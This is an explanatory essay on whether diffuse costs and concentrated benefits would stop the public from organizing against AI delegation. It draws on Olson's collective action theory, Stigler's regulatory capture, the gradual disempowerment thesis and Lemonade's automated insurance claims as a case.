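# Diffuse costs and concentrated benefits as a barrier to mobilizing against AI delegation

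## The argument and the terms it uses

People and organizations hand more and more work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems because it saves them money or time. Some researchers argue that these choices could together leave people in general with less say over the economy, the state and their culture. A second argument holds that the public would not resist this loss in time, even if most people disliked it. Each person would lose too little to have a reason to organize, while the companies that profit would have a great deal at stake. This argument draws on two theories from economics, Mancur Olson's account of group action (1965) and George Stigler's account of regulation (1971).

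### An insurer and its claims

Lemonade, a company that insures homes, cars and pets, automates more than half of its claims and pays more than half instantly, according to Quartr's *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary*, a digest of the company's own material.

The insurer benefits immediately. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* puts the cost of handling a pet claim at $44 in 2021 and $14 in 2025. Insurers track this kind of spending with the loss adjustment expense ratio, which Insurance Journal's *Lemonade Books Q3 Net Loss of $37.5 Million* (2025) defines as the cost of handling claims divided by gross earned premium. Lemonade's ratio was 7% in the third quarter of 2025, and in July 2026 the company announced a record low of 5% (Lemonade, 2026). Lemonade earned $1.05 billion in premium in 2025, so each percentage point equals about $10.5 million. In the company's blog post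 *Why Incumbents Won't Catch Up*, chief executive Daniel Schreiber estimates that the ratio at large established insurers is typically in the high single digits to low double digits.

These figures come from a company trying to attract investors, and cheaper claims have not yet made it profitable. Hemenway (2026) reported in *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* that the quarterly loss had grown from about $37.5 million a year earlier. Customers whose claims the software approves also gain, because they get their money without waiting for someone to read a file.

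The losses are harder to see. Between the third quarter of 2022 and the end of 2025, Lemonade added 1.2 million customers while its headcount fell by 6%. Schreiber compares this with Progressive, a much larger American insurer, which expanded its business by about 41% and its staff by roughly 20%. In Schreiber's phrase, "growth decouples from labor." Most of the missing jobs at Lemonade were never created, so the people who would have filled them do not know it.

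Policyholders may also lose the benefit of human judgment. In *Written Off*, Wilkins (2026) gives the example of a patient with a scratchy throat whose clinic bills a health insurer for a rapid strep test. Any human adjuster could see why the patient needed the test, and could approve the claim even if it looked wrong on the form. If software decides alone, the patient depends on its designers having foreseen the case.

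People who have no dealings with the company also lose something. Claims adjusters pay income tax. They can quit or strike, and they can tell a regulator or a reporter if their employer starts refusing claims that it owes. An insurer that needs fewer adjusters has less reason to care what adjusters will put up with. At one midsize insurer, the effect on the country is far too small to measure and does not appear in the company's accounts. The worry is the combined effect when employers, government agencies and households make the same choice millions of times.

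### Definitions

*AI delegation* means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle. Companies choose how much to delegate. Swiss Re, which sells insurance to other insurers, uses AI to find money it could recover from third parties, and the system has found hundreds of opportunities that human claims handlers had missed. People there keep the authority to decide, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. Lemonade, by contrast, has delegated many of the decisions to AI.

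*Collective human influence* is the power people have together, as workers, voters, taxpayers, consumers and officials, to steer the economy, the state and culture. Each person holds very little of it, so a single vote or resignation rarely changes anything, but a government behaves differently when it expects millions of hostile votes.

A *diffuse cost* is a loss spread over so many people that each one's share is small, even if the total is large. A *concentrated benefit* is a gain that goes to few enough people or firms that each has a large stake in keeping it. Suppose a change in the law costs each of 300 million people one dollar and brings a single firm $100 million. The public loses three times what the firm gains, but hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save a dollar, while the firm could spend tens of millions on lobbying and still come out ahead.

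In economics, a *public good* benefits everyone in a group once it is provided, whether or not they helped provide it. A law requiring a human adjuster to review every refused claim would be a public good for policyholders, since it would protect even those who had never heard of it. *Free riding* is leaving others to provide a public good that one will enjoy anyway. A free rider may know about the law and want it badly, but still do nothing because they expect it to pass or fail regardless of what they do.

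### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the most developed case that delegation erodes collective human influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence through a long series of ordinary improvements, as AI systems become the more competitive choice for work, decision making, art and even companionship. This would not require a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated betrayal by the machines, as most stories about losing control of AI do.

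Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people. One reason is that people deliberately control them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions have depended on people. Economies have needed workers, states have needed taxpayers and officials, and cultures have needed people to make them and pass them on. An institution that cannot run without people has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing, whatever its leaders think of them. Kulveit and colleagues hold that this need for human participation has kept institutions stably aligned with human interests.

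If people delegate work to AI systems, growth no longer requires that people flourish. In the paper's example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens have representation. Elections might continue, but elected officials would have less reason to fear or please voters. Restraint by individual leaders would not help much, because rivals who used more AI would displace them. Building AI systems that do what their designers intend would not be enough either, since each could serve its owner well while their combined effect left most people without influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be permanent and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

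The argument concerns incentives and does not measure how much influence people have lost so far. The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the framework presupposes institutions aligned with people closely enough to correct their own mistakes. If that overstates how well institutions serve people today, everything built on it needs to be reconsidered, including the proposed remedies. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that AI threatens whatever alignment now exists, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend. But the objection still matters in practice, because a public that already has little influence over its institutions has less to lose from AI delegation and fewer means of resisting it.

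Another doubt is about who ends up with the power. Shareholders or rulers might gain the influence that everyone else gives up, which would leave some humans more powerful than ever. This makes little difference to the problem of mobilization, because most people would lose their say either way and would find it just as hard to organize to keep it.

### Would people notice and coordinate?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to use their influence in one part of society to protect it in another, because pressure on one part spreads to the others. If citizens try to protect their place in the economy by voting for limits on automation, companies that profit from replacing workers have a motive to oppose those limits, and their growing profits give them more means to sway policy and public opinion. Each success makes them richer and the next one easier. AI may also give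 states an unprecedented hold over culture and behavior, which would make it harder for people to coordinate.

The argument from Olson and Stigler is a separate reason for the same doubt. If AI changed the labor market but didn't affect politics or culture, the spreading pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be gone. Workers would still face Olson's problem, because each could leave the campaigning to the others. If every citizen already belonged to a well-funded association that defended human influence, Olson's problem would be solved, but the association would still have to contend with companies whose wealth and reach grew every year.

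The accounts overlap on corporate lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues treat lobbying as one link in a loop between the economy and the state, while Stigler's theory explains why an industry tends to get more from regulators than the public does. Evidence that companies have captured a regulator would therefore support both. If a scattered public managed to organize, that would count mainly against Olson's theory, but it wouldn't show whether the public could keep what it had won.

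### Four premises and a conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each person or firm that delegates to AI gains privately.
2. Each act of delegation costs everyone a little collective human influence.
3. Large groups of people who each lose a little do not organize.
4. A few parties who each gain a lot do organize, and they shape the rules.

Therefore resistance to the loss of influence comes too little or too late.

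Lemonade's falling costs illustrate the first premise, though delegation can also drive customers away. Insurance Business' *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers* (2026) reports that 36% of American consumers surveyed that year by Insurity, a company that sells software to insurers, said they would be less likely to buy from an insurer that publicly uses AI. If a third of the market really stayed away, many firms would lose more by delegating than they gained. But survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, and Lemonade, which advertises its use of AI, had 23% more customers in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before.

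The second premise has the least direct evidence, and it is too strong as worded. Some delegation increases people's influence, as when a tenant uses a chatbot to contest an eviction. Influence also may not fall by the same amount with each act of delegation. A state that raises a tenth less of its revenue from workers might treat them as it did before, and change only once the share drops below some level. The argument requires only that delegation reduce collective human influence on balance.

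The third premise comes from Olson's theory. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so members withhold it even when all of them want the result. AI might widen the gap between large groups and small ones. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, considers a world in which every person has an AI system to act for them. It argues that a corporation could design its systems to share information and strategy, while systems serving people with different goals might struggle to work together. This is a conjecture, and AI could conceivably narrow the gap instead, since software that finds allies and drafts petitions would make organizing easier.

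The fourth premise is Stigler's, that an industry with much to gain from regulation will work to obtain and shape it. Both this premise and the third describe tendencies, so "do not organize" means that scattered losers will organize less often, more slowly and with less money than their stake as a group would warrant. If it meant "never organize," the many successful consumer movements would refute the argument.

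The conclusion also combines two different failures, too little resistance and resistance that comes too late. The premises give a reason to expect too little resistance, meaning that people contribute less than the cause is worth to them. The claim that resistance comes too late needs a further premise, that people's leverage (what they can withhold or impose to make institutions respond) shrinks while they wait. A public that loses a dollar a year can organize as well in the tenth year as in the first, but workers who are no longer needed cannot win much by striking.

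### Whose gains are concentrated

The phrase "diffuse costs and concentrated benefits" fits some of those who gain from AI delegation better than others. The companies that provide AI systems are few, and each has a large stake in how governments treat its products, so their gains are concentrated in the sense that Stigler's theory requires. The gains of the people who use the systems are as widespread as the losses. Lemonade falls in between. It buys technology from OpenAI, whose real-time programming interface it used to build its voice agents, and it passes part of the benefit on to 3.5 million customers as faster service.

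Often the same person gains and loses. A policyholder who gets a claim paid in seconds may work in an office that is about to stop hiring. Such people could all end up worse off even without a lobby, as another invented example shows. Suppose that each of a million people gains $10 by using an AI system, and that each person's use costs the group $20, split evenly. If everyone uses it, each person is $10 worse off. But anyone who gives it up alone loses the $10 and saves themselves only 0.002 cents. The first three premises are enough to produce this result. The fourth explains why the rules might favor delegation even after much of the public had turned against it.

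The overlap also makes public silence hard to interpret. People who do nothing about AI delegation may be free riding on a campaign they support, or they may have considered the bargain and decided they like it. In Insurity's surveys, the share of Americans who thought it a good idea for insurers to use AI fell from 29% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. At least some of that 39% may be silent because they have no objection.

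## Why large groups of small losers fail to organize

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that the members of a large group can agree completely about what they want and how to get it, and still do nothing, because each can free ride on the rest. Social scientists had commonly assumed that people with a shared interest would band together to pursue it, as workers would in unions and farmers in lobbies, because every member would be better off if the group succeeded. According to Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis."

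Olson compares such a group to the firms in a competitive market. Wheat farmers would all like a higher price, and they could have one if they all grew less. But a farmer who cuts back alone sells less wheat at the same price, since one farm is too small to move the market. So they all keep planting and the price falls. If the farmers want the government to prop up the price instead, they have to fund a lobby. A farmer who contributes has the same problem as one who plants less, because that farmer bears the cost and everyone gets the higher price.

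People who care strongly about a group may still not contribute to it. Citizens may love their country and depend on its courts and police, yet Olson points out that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, so states have to tax.

In a group of six, a sensible member might keep contributing for fear that quitting would lead others to quit and the whole effort to collapse. That fear has no basis in a group of six million, because nobody notices when one person stops contributing, so nobody changes their plans in response.

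### When one member will pay for everyone

Olson derives the result from a comparison of one member's benefit with the cost. Let *V* be the value of some public good to the whole group, *C* the cost of providing it, and *F* the fraction of the value that goes to one member. A member who pays the entire cost has a net gain of

*F* × *V* − *C*

which is positive only if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*. The member's share of the benefit has to exceed the ratio of the cost to the total benefit.

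Suppose ten shopkeepers want a streetlight that costs $1,000 and would be worth $5,000 to them altogether. An owner gains from buying it alone only if their shop gets more than a fifth of the benefit. If each shop gets a tenth, no owner will buy the light alone, since they would pay $1,000 for a $500 benefit. If one large shop gets three tenths, its owner gains $1,500 for the same $1,000, and the other nine get the light for free.

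Even when someone pays, the group usually ends up with too little. A member who receives a tenth of the benefit stops spending once another dollar would bring the group less than $10, although the group would gain from any dollar that brought it more than $1. Spending stops sooner when the largest share is smaller. Once the member with the largest share has bought as much as they want, the others have no reason to add to it. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggests that it helps explain why large countries seem to carry more than their share of the burdens of NATO and the United Nations.

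### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson sorts groups by whether any member has a reason to act. In a *privileged* group, at least one member, like the owner of the large shop, gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. The group will probably get the good and may not need an organization.

In an *intermediate* group, no member gains enough to provide the shared benefit alone, but the group is small enough that members notice whether the others are contributing. If one stops, the rest may stop too, and fear of that can keep everyone contributing. But the members may also fail to agree, and Olson thought theory could not predict which would happen.

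A *latent* group is so large that if one member contributes nothing, nobody notices and so nobody reacts. Olson's examples include taxpayers, consumers and migrant farm workers.

On this account, organizing gets harder as a group grows. Each member's share of the benefit shrinks, and it becomes less likely that a few members will together gain enough to cover the cost. The expense of finding people, bargaining with them and running an organization also rises, and the group has to meet much of it before getting any benefit.

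### A campaign to limit delegation

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a rule limiting AI delegation would be worth $100 a year to each of 100 million adults, or $10 billion a year in total. A campaign costing $100 million would certainly secure it. If every adult gave $1, each would get back $100 within a year.

By Olson's test, somebody will pay for a whole campaign only if their share of the total benefit exceeds the campaign's cost divided by that benefit. For a $100 million campaign with a $10 billion benefit, that threshold is one hundredth. If 100 million adults split the benefit equally, each adult's share is one hundred-millionth, which is a millionth of the threshold.

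Smaller gifts do not help. If every dollar raises the chance of success by the same amount, a $20 gift adds its share of the budget, 0.0000002, to the probability that the rule passes. Multiplied by $100, that gives the giver an expected return of two thousandths of a cent, or six hundredths of a cent if the rule lasted for thirty years.

Now suppose five firms would each lose $1 billion a year under the rule. One of them can spend $20 million to cut the chance of passage by 20 percentage points, which saves it an expected $200 million.

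| | One adult | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly stake in the rule | $100 | $1 billion |
| Amount spent | $20 | $20 million |
| Change in the chance of passage | +0.0000002 | −0.2 |
| Expected return to the spender in the first year | $0.00002 | $200 million |
| Return per dollar spent | $0.000001 | $10 |

Spending $20 million shifts the odds by 20 points whether the firm or the public spends it, and the public has twice as much at stake in total, $10 billion against the firm's $5 billion. Their incentives to spend differ only because of how much of the result each spender keeps.

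The firms also have a free-rider problem, because the one that pays also saves the other four $800 million. Each might wait for a rival to pay first. But any of them would rather pay than see nobody pay, which makes them a privileged group, and Olson thought it unlikely that everyone in such a group would wait forever.

The adults might try a conditional pledge, in which everyone promises to give if enough others do. Olson rejected a version of this. If the plan can go ahead without a particular person, that person may as well not sign. If it requires every signature, anyone can hold out for a bribe.

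### Members who join for something else

Some large groups do organize. Olson explains them by *selective incentives*, which are rewards that go only to people who contribute or penalties that fall only on people who don't. Punishment for not paying taxes is one example. Another is the respect of friends, who can withhold it from someone who doesn't contribute. Social pressure works best where people know each other, so Olson expected it to mobilize a large group only if that group was a federation of small ones.

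The selective incentive often has nothing to do with politics. Under Olson's *by-product* theory, large economic lobbies get their money and members from organizations that people join for other reasons. Examples include labor unions and the American Medical Association, which was among the most powerful lobbies in the United States in the mid-twentieth century. Medical societies helped defend their members against malpractice suits. One doctor who lost his membership after founding a cooperative hospital also lost his insurance, and colleagues would no longer testify for him. The association also published a journal, which 89% of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Fewer than 30% read any medical literature other than that journal and the state society's. Professors had no comparable lobby, and Olson thought the most likely reason was that they got their journals and conferences from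 separate learned societies.

The National Farmers Organization tried to recruit farmers without selling them insurance or running cooperatives, and to raise prices by persuading them to hold back their crops. Its strikes had failed by the time Olson wrote, but he said that if they ever succeeded without violence or other selective incentives, that would tend to refute his theory.

The by-product theory, however, assumes an organization that already has something to sell. According to the summary on adambrown.info, the philosopher Russell Hardin's book *Collective Action* argues that the theory explains how groups continue better than how they form. An association that adds the cost of lobbying to its insurance premiums can also lose customers to an insurer that does not lobby, unless the association has an advantage that competitors can't copy.

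This suggests that resistance to AI delegation will be strongest where an organization already exists. A medical association has the staff and money to fight over AI in clinics. But its members pay it to look after doctors, so it may have little interest in whether governments still need taxpayers or welfare offices still employ people. No comparable organization collects dues from everyone who stands to lose a little influence.

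### Does the size of the group matter?

The most damaging objection to Olson's theory came from the political scientist John Chamberlin. He argued in 1974 that Olson's claim about group size depends on treating a shared benefit like a private one, so that each person's portion shrinks as more people join. Many public goods, such as the protection of a law, can reach one more person without leaving less for everyone else.

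Suppose the population in the invented campaign doubles to 200 million adults, while the rule is still worth $100 to each of them and the campaign still costs $100 million. Each person's fraction of the benefit halves, but the total benefit doubles, so *F* × *V* is still $100. A $20 gift still returns $0.00002, so the extra 100 million people make nobody less willing to give. If the benefit were instead a fixed fund of $10 billion, each person's share would drop to $50, and Olson's claim would hold.

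Hardin makes a similar criticism. According to the account on adambrown.info, he argues that Olson conflated two ways of classifying groups, one by size and the other by whether some member would gain from providing the good alone. Small groups often have such a member, which makes them "privileged," and large groups often lack one, which makes them "latent," but neither has to be the case.

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that larger groups should sometimes be better at collective action than smaller ones. If the cost hardly rises with the number of people who benefit, a larger group has more resources to meet it. It is also more likely to contain a *critical mass*, meaning enough highly interested and resourceful people to achieve the goal. Suppose a campaign costs $100 million in any country, and one adult in a million is rich and worried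 enough to give $1 million. A country of 100 million adults would have a hundred such donors, enough to fund the whole campaign, while a country of one million adults would have only one and fall $99 million short. The advantage of size grows when members differ a lot from one another and when those who care most know each other.

Olson anticipated part of this in a footnote. If a good is so cheap that one member would buy it alone, and millions of people then join the group at no extra cost, the large group will have the good. Olson called this case empirically trivial and added that the group would get only a tiny fraction of the amount that would be best for it. That reply is fair for something like clean air, which can be provided in different amounts, but it is weaker for a law, because a hundred donors who pay for its passage have provided all of it.

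Still, if everyone's stake is about $100, even a very large population contains no one who gains $1 million from the rule, so the critical mass of a hundred donors in the example must care about something besides their own share. Early gifts may also achieve less than later ones, contrary to the assumption that every dollar counts equally. In such cases, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Research* page on critical mass theory, start-up costs create severe problems, and people may do best to bind themselves by contract.

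### People who give anyway

Many people give to causes from which they expect no personal return, perhaps because they think it right or want to show which side they are on. Olson accepted that people have moral motives and offered two replies.

Guilt and self-respect can be selective incentives, because a person who feels ashamed of not contributing suffers a penalty that contributors avoid. Counting these feelings as incentives lets the theory explain why some people contribute without material reward, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove, since almost any act of generosity would then be consistent with it. Olson recognized this problem and declined to explain any of the book's cases by moral motives, partly because nobody can prove why a person acted.

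The other reply is that even unselfish people will not make a sacrifice that has no perceptible effect. Olson compares someone who did to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail, whom even the people he was trying to help would consider "more of a crank than a saint."

The numbers in the invented campaign contradict this second reply. A $20 gift adds 0.0000002 to the chance of a rule worth $10 billion to the public, so its expected public benefit is $2,000. Someone who cared about each stranger one hundredth as much as about themselves would break even. The effect is imperceptible only in that the giver will never learn whether their $20 made the difference. Presumably many people would give because of the expected benefit, while many others would not because they need to see a result.

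Olson conceded that the theory offers little insight into religious and philanthropic lobbies, or into committed people who work for lost causes. A campaign to keep people, rather than AI, in charge of their institutions would seek a material benefit for its supporters, as a farm lobby does, but it would also appeal to dignity, fairness and the welfare of later generations. The theory is better suited to explaining the material motive than the others.

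### Votes cost little

Voting poses a different problem for the theory, because millions of people turn out even though a single vote almost never decides a national election. Olson suggests that costs below some threshold do not affect behavior. People who would never attend a party meeting or write a check will still vote, at least in good weather. He quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of the eighteenth century would have voted twenty to one to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but would not have given twenty shillings to do it.

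A latent group can have influence without organizing because voting takes little effort, as the economist Richard Wagner pointed out in a review of Olson's book. Politicians who want to win elections have a reason to offer consumers or farm laborers a favorable law even if no lobby asks for it. Olson agreed in an appendix he added in 1971, but he thought the amount of special-interest legislation in modern democracies showed how much organization still mattered.

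Voting also leaves some of the free-rider problem in place. Someone has to draft the rule, put it before the voters and monitor it afterward. Learning about it takes effort too, and a voter who studies the question for a week improves the outcome for everyone imperceptibly. Olson observes the same thing in large meetings, where participants don't prepare because their own efforts will hardly change the decision. Even when voting itself is easy, people may vote with very little information.

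The threshold could help the public if other kinds of participation became as easy as voting. Olson already put signing a petition in the same category as voting.

### Experiments with groups of up to 100

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, tested the effect of group size by giving people in groups of four and ten money that they could contribute to a public good. The larger groups did worse when each person's return from the public good fell as the group grew. When that return stayed the same, group size made no significant difference.

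Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) extended the test from groups of ten to groups of 40 and 100 in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 participants from economics classes at Indiana University and the University of Arizona. In each round, every student divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account paid its owner one cent, while a token in the group account paid every member of the group a fraction of a cent, usually 0.30 or 0.75, whether or not they had contributed.

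At the 0.30 rate, a student who moves a token to the group account loses 0.7 cents, so a selfish student contributes nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each token earns its owner 1.2 cents in a group of four and 30 cents in a group of 100.

Most experiments had ten rounds. A hundred students would not fit in the laboratory and would have been expensive to pay, so in most cases they logged in over several weeks and earned up to three extra points on their final course average. In ten experiments, students took part in a single session and earned cash.

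At a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than the groups of four and ten. At 0.75, size made no discernible difference. The groups of 100 put roughly 30 to 40% of their tokens into the group account. In the last round, 35 to 40% of their members gave nothing, while 15 to 20% gave everything. Some of those who gave nothing may have forgotten to log in, because the software recorded a zero for anyone who didn't, and over a third of the students in these groups missed the later rounds. Three cash experiments with groups of 40 produced higher contributions than the versions for course credit.

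Isaac and colleagues suggest that students were partly signaling to each other. Someone who gives in one round may hope to encourage others to give in the next, and in a large group each of the others needs to give less in response for the first giver to break even. At the 0.30 rate, a student in a group of four breaks even if the other three respond to each token with an average of 0.78 tokens apiece, while in a group of 100 an average of 0.02 is enough. Signaling cannot explain gifts in the final round, when there are no later gifts to encourage, so they also consider fairness and the "warm glow" of contributing.

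These results refute the idea that large numbers alone make people free ride. They are weaker evidence against the rest of Olson's theory, because the experimenters held fixed the return on each person's contribution, which Olson expected to shrink as groups grew. When Isaac and colleagues cut that return to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributions decayed substantially. Contributions also fell over time in two 40-round experiments with ten experienced players and a return of 0.30, from an average of 57.5% to 6.8%.

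*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports that laboratory groups of up to 100 people still provided a public good when each individual's impact was almost negligible, much as small groups did. This is stronger evidence against Olson than a test of group size alone, because the experiments also lowered each person's return. In a mathematical model by Wang and Zudenkova (2014), where people contribute repeatedly but sometimes lack the means to, adding members encourages cooperation in relatively small groups and discourages it in relatively large ones.

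No laboratory experiment comes close to the conditions of a national campaign. In the invented example, a person who gives a dollar gets back one millionth of a dollar, which is 30,000 times less than the lowest return that Isaac and colleagues tested. Their students were also given a group account and told exactly what it would pay. Nobody had to found an organization, recruit strangers or persuade them that the good was worth having.

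### Large stakes and selfish givers

The remaining handicap, whatever the group's size, is that personal stakes are small and nobody notices individual contributions. It might seem to disappear if people believed a great deal was at risk. Olson allows for this in a footnote on utopian movements, observing that even a minute share of an infinite benefit could be worth more than the cost of contributing. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could end in human extinction, and anyone who agrees has far more than $100 at stake.

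But with the odds in the invented campaign, a $20 gift pays for itself only if the giver values the rule at $100 million or more. A person who valued it at $10 million, perhaps because they thought their life depended on it, would get back $2 in expectation. If they were purely selfish, they would keep the $20 and hope that other people paid. The campaign therefore needs supporters who care about others, enjoy taking part or get something for joining, whereas the five firms can fund their side out of self-interest alone.

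## Why a few large gainers shape the rules

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, described politics as a market in which industries buy favors from political parties. He argued that industries usually obtain the regulations that govern them, and that these regulations work mainly for the industries' benefit. Many economists of the time assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public.

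This became the standard account of *regulatory capture*, the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase.

### What an industry wants from the state

A government can tax people and forbid them to trade, which no company can lawfully do. Stigler lists four ways an industry can profit from that power.

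An industry can ask the government for money. American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, whether or not they carried mail. But a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

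An industry can also ask the government to hold back substitutes for its product or promote goods that people buy with it. Butter producers, for example, would like people to eat less margarine and more bread. Workers have sought this kind of protection too. Building unions used construction codes to oppose labor-saving materials. An industry can ask for fixed prices as well. A ban on paying interest on checking accounts kept banks from bidding against each other for deposits.

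When Stigler wrote, limits on oil imports cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry, but refiners preferred the limits because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer.

### Payment in votes and money

A party has to maintain an organization and win elections, so Stigler says that an industry that wants its help must provide votes and resources. The resources include campaign contributions, fundraising by executives, and jobs for party workers. Stigler guesses that so many politicians are lawyers because companies can reward them legally by hiring their law firms, but would have to bribe a politician who was a doctor.

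Stigler thought voters would reject the oil quotas if they understood them and could vote on them directly. But voting on every such question would be far too burdensome, so people elect representatives and leave most decisions to them. Like Olson, he thought voters have little reason to become informed. A traveler learns about trains and planes before choosing one, but a voter who studies whether railroads or airlines deserve a subsidy has dozens of other policies to study as well.

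As a result, the system acts on strong preferences and disregards weak ones, even those that most people share. If a representative refuses favors to ten large industries, those industries will work to elect someone more obliging. The people who would pay for all ten favors could, in principle, defend the representative. But someone who would pay a little more for fuel because of one favor and for food because of another probably won't base their vote on either.

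Stigler did not think industries get everything they want. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Official procedures also cause delays and give a say to outsiders, such as towns that want to keep an unprofitable rail line.

### Truck weights and professional licenses

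Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Stigler predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railroads carried goods over long distances on which trucks were weak competitors, and where the roads were good enough to take the weight. In symbols, he estimated

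*weight limit* = *a* + *b* × (trucks per 1,000 farm residents) + *c* × (average length of rail haul) + *d* × (share of highways with a high-quality surface)

for four-wheel and six-wheel trucks separately. All three factors were statistically significant and worked in the predicted direction.

The other test concerned licenses, which keep newcomers out of an occupation by making unlicensed practice a crime. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier if its members were numerous and concentrated in large cities, where they could organize more easily. But more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and many of those had the opposite sign from what he predicted. When he combined the occupations, urban concentration was clearly associated with earlier licensing (a t-statistic of 4.00, where about 2 is the usual threshold), while size was not (0.59). Ease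 of organizing seems to have mattered more than the number of votes, as Olson would have expected.

Organized customers may also have slowed licensing. Veterinarians served livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock began licensing them later. Licensed occupations were also less likely to work for businesses, which have a reason to resist paying more for labor. A profession that wanted the law to reserve certain tasks for humans would face the same opposition from employers who hoped to delegate those tasks to AI.

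The results of both tests could also reflect efforts to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that thinly populated states would have longer rail hauls and also fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Licensing might have come first to cities because more people there needed protection from incompetent practitioners. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, calls the analysis crude and notes that Stigler himself found only a "modicum" of support in part of it.

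Events also went against the theory. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States removed many of the barriers to entry that Stigler had explained. It had also adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed.

### Why the industry does not get everything

In 1976, the economist Sam Peltzman gave a more careful version of Stigler's theory. He later explained in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989) that the theory assumes politicians pursue their own interests, so groups can influence them by offering support. But consumers can offer support too. A regulator who wants the most support has to weigh the support a higher price would gain from the industry against the support it would lose from consumers.

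The regulator's political support, *M*(*p*, *π*), falls when the price *p* rises and grows when the industry's profit *π* rises. The regulator raises the price until the support lost from angry consumers equals the support gained from a more profitable industry. At the price a monopolist would choose, a further increase brings no more profit, so no gain in support offsets the loss from consumers. The regulator therefore stops below that price.

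Suppose a product costs nothing to make and 100 − *p* people buy it at a price of *p* dollars. Profit is then *p* × (100 − *p*), which peaks at $2,500 when the price is $50.

| Increase in price | Industry gains | Consumers lose | Consumers' loss per dollar gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $5 | $475.00 | $487.50 | $1.03 |
| $20 to $25 | $275.00 | $387.50 | $1.41 |
| $40 to $45 | $75.00 | $287.50 | $3.83 |
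| $45 to $50 | $25.00 | $262.50 | $10.50 |

The first increase is tempting to a regulator because consumers lose only slightly more than the firms gain, and the firms are better organized. The last increase brings the firms only $25 and costs consumers more than ten times as much. Even a regulator who cared much more about the industry's support than about consumers' might refuse it.

In 1983 Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, focused on the gap between what consumers lose and what the industry gains. Economists call this gap a deadweight cost because nobody receives that money. As it grows, the industry gets less out of each dollar that consumers lose, so it has less reason to press for more, and consumers have more reason to resist. Becker concluded that competition between pressure groups limits wasteful favors, although the outcome also depends on how efficiently each group turns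 money and effort into pressure.

Under Peltzman's model, even a government friendly to AI companies would probably impose some limits on AI delegation. For instance, it might require companies to tell customers when they are talking to software, since that would cost the companies little and please many voters. It would be less willing to impose limits that greatly reduced the companies' profits.

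Becker's argument offers some hope that resistance would grow as delegation became more harmful. But people have to notice a loss before they will oppose it, and a loss of influence does not show up in prices. The argument can also count against limits on delegation. If a law made Lemonade handle pet claims as it did in 2021, each claim would cost an extra $30 in labor. Unless customers valued the human attention that much, the waste would strengthen the law's opponents.

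### Four types of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that capture theory was misguided. In the late 1970s he sent students to study government agencies and test the theory, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on the resulting 1980 book, *The Politics of Regulation*. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that Wilson instead classified policy changes by whether they concentrate or disperse their costs and their benefits. The table gives the four combinations, with examples from a Stanford business school handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

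| | Concentrated benefits | Dispersed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| Dispersed costs | Client politics (river and harbor projects) | Majoritarian politics (increases in welfare) |

Stigler's theory is mainly about client politics. A law that protected AI providers from lawsuits would be an example, because a few companies would gain and the people their products later harmed would bear the cost. Copyright is closer to interest-group politics, since publishers and film studios also have a lot at stake and can pay for lobbyists.

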